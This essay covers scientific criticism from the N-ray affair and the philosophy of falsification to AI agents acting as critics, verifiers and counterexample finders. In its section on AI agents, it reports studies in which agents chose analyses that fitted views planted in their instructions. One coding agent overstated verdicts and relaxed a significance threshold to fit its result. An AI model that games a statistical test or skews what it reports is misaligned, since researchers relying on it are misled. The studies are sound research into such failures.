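# Scientific debate and adversarial review as safeguards against error, and whether AI systems can take part in them

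## What scientific criticism is for and how its parts fit together

Scientific criticism is the search for errors in researchers' claims. Scientists try to refute theories, review one another's manuscripts, repeat experiments, reanalyze published data and argue with colleagues who disagree with them. Each of these practices is a safeguard because it can show that a claim is wrong. A critic is a person or AI system that looks for faults in someone else's claim, and a judge is whoever decides which side of a dispute is right. AI systems can now do some of the critic's work. How much of it a research community should give them depends on which errors each safeguard can catch and why researchers need other people to find their errors.

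### The N-ray affair

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays had been discovered eight years earlier, and physicists expected more discoveries of the sort. The new rays seemed to pass through wood and metal but not water, and to make a faint spark or a phosphorescent screen very slightly brighter. Researchers at other laboratories, most of them French, soon reported seeing the effect too. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, a professor of medical physics at Nancy reported N-rays coming from rabbits, frogs and the human brain. The Spectator (1907) later counted 176 original papers on the rays between 1903 and 1906.

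Many other physicists saw nothing. Believers replied that the effect lay at the limit of visibility and that the sceptics' eyes were not sensitive enough. Robert Wood, an optics specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had failed to find the rays in his own laboratory and went to Nancy in 1904 to watch the experiments. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, by the psychologist Terence Hines, reprints Wood's letter to *Nature* about the visit.

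Wood's hosts began with a small electric spark behind ground glass. An aluminium lens concentrated the rays on the spark, and they said that a hand in the rays' path would change its brightness. Wood saw no change. They blamed his eyes, so he proposed that they watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the way. They got none right. While he held his hand still in the path of the rays, they reported the screen repeatedly brightening and darkening.

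In the next experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter located the bright places by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter still found the bright places in the same positions. The visit is remembered for this trick, though Wood gave it only half a sentence. He then asked whether the experimenter could tell from the screen which way the prism was facing. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Later, Wood's host told him that holding a steel file before the eyes made the hands of a dimly lit clock easier to see. Wood replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size, and his host saw the hands just as well.

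Three trials are few, and someone guessing left or right would miss all of them one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), so the score is quite consistent with guesswork. It is hardly consistent with the claim, since a person who could really see the rays would almost never miss three times running. The successful tests were all blind, meaning that the observer did not know whether the supposed cause was present. In the Nancy physicists' own demonstrations the observer did know, and expectation easily influences judgements of brightness at the edge of visibility.

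The believers thought that photographs guarded against this, but Wood was unconvinced. The spark's brightness fluctuated by about a quarter, and each picture was the sum of many five-second exposures, with the operator shifting the plate holder by hand between the "rays on" and "rays off" images. An operator who knew which was which could unknowingly expose one side for a fraction of a second longer, so their expectations could still affect the photographs.

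A careful reader who knew optics could have raised one of Wood's objections from a description of the apparatus, without visiting. The slit that admitted the rays to the prism was two or three millimetres wide, yet the experimenters reported bright and dark places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. A beam that wide should have blurred such fine detail. When Wood expressed surprise, his hosts told him that this was one of the rays' "inexplicable and astonishing properties", and they could have given the reader the same reply.

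Wood also proposed a better experiment. Water supposedly stopped the rays, so one person would place either a wet or a dry paper screen in front of the source and record which one was used. Both screens would be sealed in aluminium so that they looked alike. A second person would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place. Wood thought a dozen photographs would settle the matter, and that believers and sceptics should run such trials together.

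Within months of the letter, almost nobody believed in N-rays, according to APS. Blondlot never conceded and went on studying them for years. Earlier failures to repeat his work had not settled the dispute, because every failure could be blamed on the observer's insensitive eyes. The confirmations mostly came from observers using the same sort of detector, so they added much less evidence than their number suggests.

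### Kinds of error

Blondlot made a mistake in design. A study has a flawed design when its result would have come out much the same whether or not the claim was true. Readers can sometimes see this from the published methods, as with the slit, but sometimes they would have to be in the laboratory to see it, because a paper need not disclose what the person at the plate holder knew.

A slip in a calculation or proof is easier to deal with. Anyone with the competence and patience can find it by checking the written steps, and once a critic has pointed to the line, there is usually little left to argue about.

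Selective reporting leaves no such trace, because researchers who run several studies or analyses and publish only the ones that came out well may report every number accurately. Suppose a team tests twenty treatments, none of which works, and counts a result as positive when chance alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees that one result and doesn't know about the other nineteen cannot tell it from a real effect. Pharmaceutical companies have withheld or distorted results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025).

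Fraud differs from other errors in that its author tries to hide it. Critics usually assume that the data are what the paper describes, and a competent forger produces data that would support the conclusion if they were real. Cyril Burt falsified data on class and intelligence. Andrew Wakefield claimed in 1998 to have linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and no one debunked the claim for twelve years.

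Finally, a sound, honestly reported study can reach a false conclusion by chance. A field might test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With the 5% threshold, and studies that detect a true effect 80% of the time, researchers would get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones (5% of the other 900), so more than a third of the 125 positive findings would be wrong. Only new data can show which ones, however closely someone reads the papers. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives, but the same studies would then miss more of the true effects. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt has pointed out that this choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, so readers who rely on a published result also rely on the researchers to have weighed those consequences much as the readers would.

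### Where a claim meets criticism

The first critic of a claim is its author. Blondlot, for example, could have tried Wood's tests on himself with the help of one assistant. Co-authors and colleagues come next, in group meetings and seminars. In many fields strangers also criticize the work once it is posted as a preprint, a version of the paper released before a journal has accepted it. At the journal, other researchers assess the manuscript in peer review before an editor decides whether to publish it.

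More checks become possible after a paper is published. Readers send letters and comments. Some obtain the data and attempt a reproduction, rerunning the same analysis to see whether they get the reported result, or a robustness reanalysis, trying other reasonable analyses on the same data. Others attempt a replication, testing the same claim with new or independent data. If someone finds a serious fault, the journal can publish a correction or retract the paper.

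These later checks can catch errors that a reader of the manuscript cannot, but they take more work, so they happen less often. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, scientists repeat only some experimental results, although many people imagine that every result is independently repeated. Scientists accept many results on trust, and they have to take critiques and reports of failed replications on trust too. Readers of Wood's letter, for example, had not been in the dark room at Nancy and had only his word that he had moved the prism.

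### Why the safeguard lies in the community

Physicists corrected the N-ray error even though Blondlot never changed his mind. Several thinkers have based accounts of scientific knowledge on cases like this, and they look for the source of its reliability more in the relations between scientists than in the virtues of any individual scientist.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people are fallible, and that they can be justified in their beliefs only where others are free to attack those beliefs. He thought criticism was useful even when an opinion is true, because it reminds people of the reasons for holding it. When an opinion is only partly true, criticism improves it by supplying what it left out. Mill also set conditions on how people should argue, praising anyone with the "honesty to state what his opponents and their opinions really are", though he conceded that people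 constantly misrepresent one another in good faith. He thought abuse did the most harm when it came from defenders of the prevailing opinion, because it deters people from voicing the contrary one.

Mill expected criticism to improve opinions, but Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for holding that science advances by refuting its theories, expected it to eliminate false ones. In a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* quoted in idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he held that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than from individual scientists trying to be objective. A scientist can be wholly convinced of a theory without doing harm, so long as competitors take the conviction as a challenge. Popper added that the disputants need an arbiter, which in the natural sciences is public experience that anybody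 who takes the trouble can repeat. The appeal to insensitive eyes broke this condition because it made the evidence for N-rays private to those who could already see them.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, identified organised scepticism as one of the norms of science as an institution. Under this norm, scientists suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, including beliefs that other institutions treat as sacred. Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He attributed what he called the "virtual absence of fraud" in science to the scrutiny of fellow experts, to whom every scientist is accountable.

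The cases of Burt and Wakefield make that last phrase hard to accept, but they damage Merton's premise more than his mechanism. If scrutiny keeps scientists honest, it does so only where they expect it to expose them soon enough to matter to them. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1988 that the threat to a scientist's reputation is enough of a deterrent, but that also depends on detection. Where detection is unlikely or slow, the wish for credit is as much a reason to cheat as a reason not to.

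Helen Longino's account goes further than these and is the most useful for asking who may take part. She argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, some of which nobody has evidence for. At Nancy, one such assumption was that a trained eye can reliably judge the brightness of a faint spark. People who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, so the only check on it is criticism from others. Longino sets out four conditions under which such criticism is effective. There must be venues for it, such as journals and conferences. There must be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to it. The standards by which people argue must be publicly accessible. Finally, there must be tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning that any perspective has the capacity to contribute at the outset, though a participant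 can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or to answer it. Rolin (2021) stresses that these are norms for communities, which a scientist cannot satisfy alone, and that Longino also asks for a diversity of perspectives among the critics.

The philosopher Anna Leuschner objects that the third condition is circular, because a community needs objective standards to count as objective, yet objectivity is supposed to come from the community. Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman and Susan Haack, oppose the whole approach. They hold that scientists are persuaded by what they take to be the best evidence, and that public knowledge is simply the sum of many sound individual judgements. The N-ray case partly supports them, since a researcher working alone can use blinding. But Blondlot did not use it, and neither, it seems, did most of those who confirmed his results. The person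 who did use it had already looked for the rays and failed to find them. So even if the standard of good evidence belongs to individuals, in this case it took an outsider with a motive to apply it.

### Three ways for an AI system to take part

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text from a user. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, so that it can take an action, read the result and choose the next action over many steps.

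An AI system can be a tool for a human critic. A reviewer who asks a model to recompute the percentages in a manuscript, and then checks each discrepancy before mentioning it, is using the model roughly like a calculator or a spell-checker. The reviewer still decides what errors to allege and is responsible if an allegation is false.

An AI system becomes a critic in its own right when it forms an objection itself and the objection reaches an author, editor or judge without a person first adopting it. The system's accuracy then matters much more. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the critic reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound papers or passages that it wrongly reports as faulty. Both rates are needed to describe accuracy, because a critic that objects to everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless.

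Membership in the scientific community requires accountability as well as accuracy. For Merton, scientists are accountable to their peers, and for Longino, participants keep their standing only while they respond to criticism. On those terms, an AI system would have to defend an objection under questioning, withdraw it if shown to be mistaken, and lose credibility if it kept making the same mistake. Whether a present-day model can do this, or whether a person or company must always answer on its behalf, is a separate question from how many errors it finds.

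How much membership matters depends on the criticism. Another of Merton's norms, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria whatever its source, and for some objections this is easy. If a model points to a wrong sum in a table, the reader can check the sum, so the model's standing hardly matters. If an agent reports that it reran a paper's analysis and got a different answer, the reader is in the same position as readers of *Nature* in September 1904, and must either trust the report or obtain the code and data and rerun the analysis.

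## Testing a claim by trying to refute it

When Wood removed the prism at Nancy, he relied on a simple inference. If the prism was spreading N-rays into a spectrum, the bright places should have vanished along with it. The experimenter went on finding them, so they had some other source. Let H stand for a hypothesis and O for an observation that it predicts. The reasoning is then:

1. If H, then O.
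2. Not O.
3. Therefore, not H.

If a hypothesis H implies an observation O, and O does not occur, then H is false. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*, and it is valid whatever H and O are. Inferring H from O is not valid, because another hypothesis may predict the same observation. Observers would have reported a brighter spark if N-rays were real, but they would also have reported one if they merely expected to see it.

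In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper based his account of science on the fact that observations can refute a universal law but can't prove it. Scientific laws are universal, so they cover cases that nobody has examined. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan contradicts the claim. Popper therefore counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this standard, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not. He called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", but denied that survival showed that it was true or even probable.

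### Which assumption is at fault?

An experiment rarely tests H by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out this difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using an example from optics. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles, and that physicists could have changed those instead. The first premise should therefore read "If H and A₁ and A₂ and so on, then O", where the A's are auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction shows only that H or at least one of the A's is false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must work out which organ is diseased from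 symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

Popper conceded that a determined defender can always save a theory in this way. His rule was that scientists may blame an auxiliary assumption, provided that its replacement yields new predictions that could also fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet must be and found Neptune there in 1846.

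By this rule, even the defence at Nancy that some people's eyes were not sensitive enough was respectable at first. It implied that people with sensitive eyes could tell where a hidden hand was, and Wood tested this. The defence became an evasion once those people had failed the test and the believers carried on as before.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought the rule was still too strict. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, but this time astronomers searched for an unseen body and found none. They knew of the discrepancy for decades and kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" that scientists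 protect from refutation by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of these predictions are confirmed, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

Lakatos's standard fits the history better than Popper's rule, but it is less useful to a critic assessing a new paper. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury, and could not have known beforehand that they would be right only about Uranus. Lakatos also allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so his standard doesn't establish when a defender should give up. A critic can still test the auxiliary assumptions separately, for instance by checking that the apparatus would have detected the effect if it were present.

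### Degrees of refutation

Many hypotheses do not completely rule out any result. A drug that works will still fail in some trials, so researchers have to compare how probable a result would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be under a rival hypothesis. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

In three trials, the Nancy physicists had to say which way the prism was facing, and they were wrong each time. Someone guessing would get all three wrong with probability 1/8. Someone who could see the rays and was right 95% of the time would do so with probability 0.05³, or 1/8,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of guessing. By Bayes's theorem, a reader should multiply their earlier odds on guessing by this ratio. A believer who had put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the rays should then have put them at 10 to 1 against.

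Duhem's objection can also be put in numbers. Suppose a believer thinks only one observer in ten has eyes sensitive enough to see the rays. The believer then expects nine in ten sceptics to see nothing if the rays are real, and all of them to see nothing if the rays are not. One sceptic's failure therefore favours the rays being unreal by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so it barely changes the believer's confidence.

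The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2006) objected that Popper's followers recommended theories that had withstood severe criticism but never showed that any method of testing is severe. On her account, a claim C has evidence in its favour only if it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is" (Mayo 2024). Severity is a matter of degree, and one can often calculate it.

Suppose a researcher gives volunteers a useless food supplement and measures twenty independent outcomes, such as sleep, memory and blood pressure. The researcher tests each at the 5% level, finds that memory "improved", and reports only that. Because the researcher would have reported whichever outcome succeeded, the chance of at least one false success was about 64%, as it was for the team with twenty useless treatments. A false claim that the supplement does something therefore had only a 36% chance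 of failing, rather than the 95% a reader would assume, so the test was not severe. If the outcomes were correlated, as they usually are, the chance of a false success would be somewhat lower. Dividing the threshold by twenty, to 0.25%, would bring that chance back to about 5%, but the test would miss more real effects.

Many Bayesian statisticians do not accept that the other nineteen outcomes matter. They hold the Likelihood Principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the competing hypotheses make those data. On this view, the memory scores provide the same evidence whether or not anyone measured blood pressure. Mayo (2025) treats the central dispute as whether a method's error rates still matter once the results are in.

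The dispute matters less than it seems to for a reader who sees only the successful outcome. That reader learns that the researcher found something to report. Suppose the supplement, if it works, improves one outcome, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting this. With a single planned outcome, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. With twenty outcomes to choose from, the researcher has a 92% chance of finding a success to report if the supplement works and a 64% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.4. On either view, the reader needs to know about the other nineteen outcomes.

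### Committing to the test in advance

Preregistration is meant to supply that information. Before collecting data, researchers record their hypotheses, outcome measures, rules for excluding data and plan of analysis. Somebody must later compare this record with the paper for preregistration to work. If the supplement researcher registers memory as the only outcome, a false claim again has only a 5% chance of passing. If they register all twenty outcomes, readers can see the nineteen failures.

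In a registered report, reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the data are collected. The journal then commits to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. Authors no longer need a positive result to get published, and reviewers can object to a flawed design while there is still time to change it. Wood's proposed trial with sealed wet and dry screens would have suited the format well.

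*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The gap is very large, but nobody randomly assigned the studies to a format. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat a finding they distrust, and such hypotheses would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues therefore call less publication bias and fewer false positives only a "plausible factor". *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a doctoral thesis (O'Mahony, 2023), found relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to match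 registered reports closely with standard ones. A count of positive results does not measure accuracy either, because studies too small to detect real effects would also bring the figure down to 44%. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) find the early evidence more encouraging but still say that registered reports are not a universal solution.

The 96% rate of positive results is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, 80% of results would be positive. Psychology studies are notorious for having a lower chance than that, and Scheel infers in *Positive result rates in psychology* that researchers probably under-report negative results.

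### POPPER: an automated attempt at refutation

Language models can propose hypotheses much faster than people can test them. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents that does the testing. A user supplies a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein in the immune system), and a tolerable false positive rate, which was 10% in the main experiments. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is that no such relationship exists.

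One agent designs a test. It can read the names and descriptions of the tables in a database but not the data, which prevents it from picking a test because the numbers look promising. The agent proposes a statement that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70 activity does not correlate with the activity of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. After the agent criticizes and revises its proposal, a language model separately rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies the statement, and the system discards proposals with low ratings. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis, which returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the statement is true.

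A system that could keep testing until something succeeded would eventually validate almost anything, which is the same problem as with the twenty outcomes. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is ½, then e = 1/(2√p), which averages exactly 1 when every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The system multiplies the e-values together after each test and declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 10, which is 1 divided by the tolerated error rate of 0.1.

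A gambler could start with £1 and stake everything they have on each test, betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's average wealth never rises above £1, no matter when they choose to stop. At most one in ten such gamblers can finish with £10 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed £1. The gambler loses money on failed tests, whereas the supplement researcher left them out.

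Huang and colleagues report the tests for ZAP70. Their running totals are consistent with κ = ½ when the third test, which produced no p-value, is counted as p = 1.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70 protein binds to parts of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity correlates across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
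| Rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis implies each statement the system tests, which is hard to ensure. In the correlation test, for example, ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active mainly in immune cells, so their activity could rise and fall together across tissues even if neither affected the other. A low p-value therefore refutes the null hypothesis only if we assume that nothing else links the two, which is another instance of Duhem's problem.

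To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets so that no relationship remained. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, POPPER validated 10.3% of the false hypotheses and 64% of the true ones in a collection spanning six fields. In two sets about immune genes, it validated 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses and 58% and 59% of the true ones. When they combined the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard technique that assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point, the false positive rate in the six-field collection rose to 31%. Without the relevance check, the rate on the interleukin-2 set reached 34%. POPPER's results are encouraging, but shuffling also removes misleading correlations like the one involving immune cells, so error rates on real data could be higher.

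The choice of model matters as much as the statistics. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the same procedure validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The most common causes of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and poorly designed tests (28%). The team also gave the interleukin-2 task to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. POPPER was about ten times faster, and its error rates did not differ significantly from theirs, though with nine people only a large difference would have been detectable.

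POPPER departs from Popper's own method by trying to refute the negation of a hypothesis, whereas he wanted scientists to try to refute the theory they favour. If those attempts keep failing, the system reports the hypothesis as "not validated", never as "false". The system comes closer to Mayo's idea, since a hypothesis passes only on results that would be rare if it were wrong.

### Whether AI agents look for refutations unprompted

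POPPER's designers built the search for contrary evidence into the procedure. Many models neglect this search when the procedure doesn't require it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and feel encouraged. The actual rule is "increasing numbers", so trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it.

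In variants of this game, all eleven model configurations proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. Configurations that tried to break their guess more often also found the rule more often. Prompting the models to consider opposites, or to track two complementary rules, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that counting triples this way is an imperfect measure of attempts to refute a guess, because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. This matters less for broad rules, which made up most of those they used.

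AI agents show a similar pattern in research tasks. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. The agent gathered evidence but did not use it in 68% of the records, and it revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. Some tasks only required an agent to follow a known procedure, which left little to refute, but even in the domains that called for hypotheses, 63% of records contained a claim the agent never tested. A language model labelled the records, and the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025.

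Newer models differ widely. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports confirmation effects of more than 40 percentage points for two GPT-5.6 models, and no detectable effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

Yet Sonnet 4.6 did search selectively when someone gave it a belief to start from. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents running on this model analysed survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, but half also had a short paragraph in their instructions expressing a pro-immigration view, and the other half had one expressing an anti-immigration view. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

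In the first round the two groups' estimates were nearly identical. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. The final gap was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. One result illustrates Duhem's point. Both sides saw a small negative association in the simplest model, which an anti-immigration agent took as a finding and a pro-immigration agent blamed on differences between countries. Agents still reached opposing conclusions after Miao and colleagues had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

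Reading the reports did little to expose this. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the analyses. Three human experts checked each analysis in a sample of forty, and at least two of the three passed it in 78% of cases. The reviewers may well have been right about each individual analysis, since the fault lay in the choice among a hundred.

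Agents do not always skew their estimates so easily. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (2026), two coding agents were explicitly told to look for defensible analyses that favoured the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 19% to 26% for one and from 23% to 25% for the other, both within the margin of error. One agent instead reached verdicts more favourable than its estimates supported, and in one run it relaxed the threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10. This is easier to catch than a skewed choice of analysis, because the mismatch is visible in the report. Some systems also withdraw their own claims. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop* (2026) describes one that confidently identified three mechanisms, then retracted the identifications as further evidence showed that none of its candidate explanations fitted.

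Ordinary preregistration is weaker when a study uses a language model to take its measurements, such as by classifying texts, because anyone can run a released model in private, see the results, and only then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to the analysis before the model that will run it exists.

Miao and colleagues suggest a way to detect selective reporting after the fact. Their agents sample and log many plausible analyses of the same data, and the "m-value" is the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, more than twice what unselective reporting would produce. Each agent run costs about $1.68 and takes about fifteen minutes,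 so a journal could afford the check. But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce, so a researcher who found a better method that the agents missed could wrongly appear to have chosen it for its result.

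## Counterexamples, arithmetic checks and machine-checked proofs

A journal that used the m-value would have to trust the agents that calculated it. Some criticism, such as pointing out a wrong sum in a table, requires no such trust because the recipient can check it.

A counterexample has the same property. Most theorems are universal claims, so one exception refutes them, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. A counterexample may take decades to find, but checking it may take only minutes. Duhem's difficulty hardly arises in mathematics, since faulty apparatus can't explain the exception.

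### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Anyone who knows the output can recover the input, because the second number is y, and subtracting its square from the first leaves x.

The Jacobian determinant of a map, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks tiny regions around a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed near that point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

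In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that refutes this. Writing u for xy + 1, its three outputs are:

- y²u(3u + 1) + zu³
- 3xy²(3u + 1) + 3xzu² + y
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra to confirm by hand and moments with software. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map is therefore not reversible, because this output could have come from any of the three inputs. For the second input, u and 3u + 1 are both −1/2, and the first output is 9/4 × 1/4 − 13/2 × 1/8 = 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. The other outputs are as easy to work out.

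The same map disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add variables and leave them unchanged. The conjecture could still be true in two dimensions (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, but the result could be checked without trusting him or the model. Others confirmed it with the proof-checking program Lean on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) later did so with another such program, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

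### Searching for counterexamples with AI

Language models were poor at finding counterexamples not long ago. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The model is given the problem and the faulty program, and must supply an input for which the program gives a wrong answer. Running the program on that input shows whether the model has succeeded. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with the ability to run code, found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. A model can evidently write a correct program for a problem without being able to find where someone else's program fails.

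That model is long out of date. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* describes a 2026 test on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. A submission counted only if it was a machine-checked proof of the conjecture or of its negation. The best model settled 147 conjectures, or 30%, with a budget of $50 per attempt. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten noteworthy conjectures that AI systems disproved in 2026. The list shows what AI systems can do but not how often they fail, because it leaves out the false conjectures for which they searched and found nothing.

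The most informative evidence on ordinary research papers comes from a study by Dekoninck, Gehrunger and colleagues for MathArena, a project that evaluates AI systems on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team took papers from arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post their preprints, and had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample then went through a verification step and received a severity rating. An "edge" finding is a gap in the literal wording where the intended meaning is clear, as when a theorem about "all whole numbers" fails only for zero and the author plainly meant positive numbers. A "minor" finding is an error with a simple repair, and a "major" finding is one that requires reworking a central claim.

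| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the earlier period, nearly two-thirds of the papers contained a main theorem that was false as written, though most of these theorems were easy to fix. Major errors appeared in 39 papers in the earlier period and in 2 of the 137 papers in the later one, a fall of three-quarters in the share of papers affected. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 papers would have had major errors, and there would have been two or fewer only about one time in a hundred. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall, and the rise in the share of papers with no counterexample is far too large to be due to chance.

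Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him that they do this, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. But the study did not record which authors had checked their drafts with AI, so the two groups cannot be compared. Another explanation he suggests is that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. The mix of subjects and authors could also have changed.

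Even if checking by authors explains the whole fall in the measured error rate, that fall may overstate how much the papers improved. Suppose ten papers in a hundred contain a major error and a model can find six of them. If every author uses that model and corrects what it finds, the four errors it misses will remain, and a researcher who then searches the papers with the same model will find none. The measured error rate will have fallen from 6% to zero, while the true rate will have fallen from 10% to 4%. Real authors used various models, and a model can find on a second attempt what it missed on the first, so the actual effect would be weaker. A search with a quite different checker would show how much of the improvement is real.

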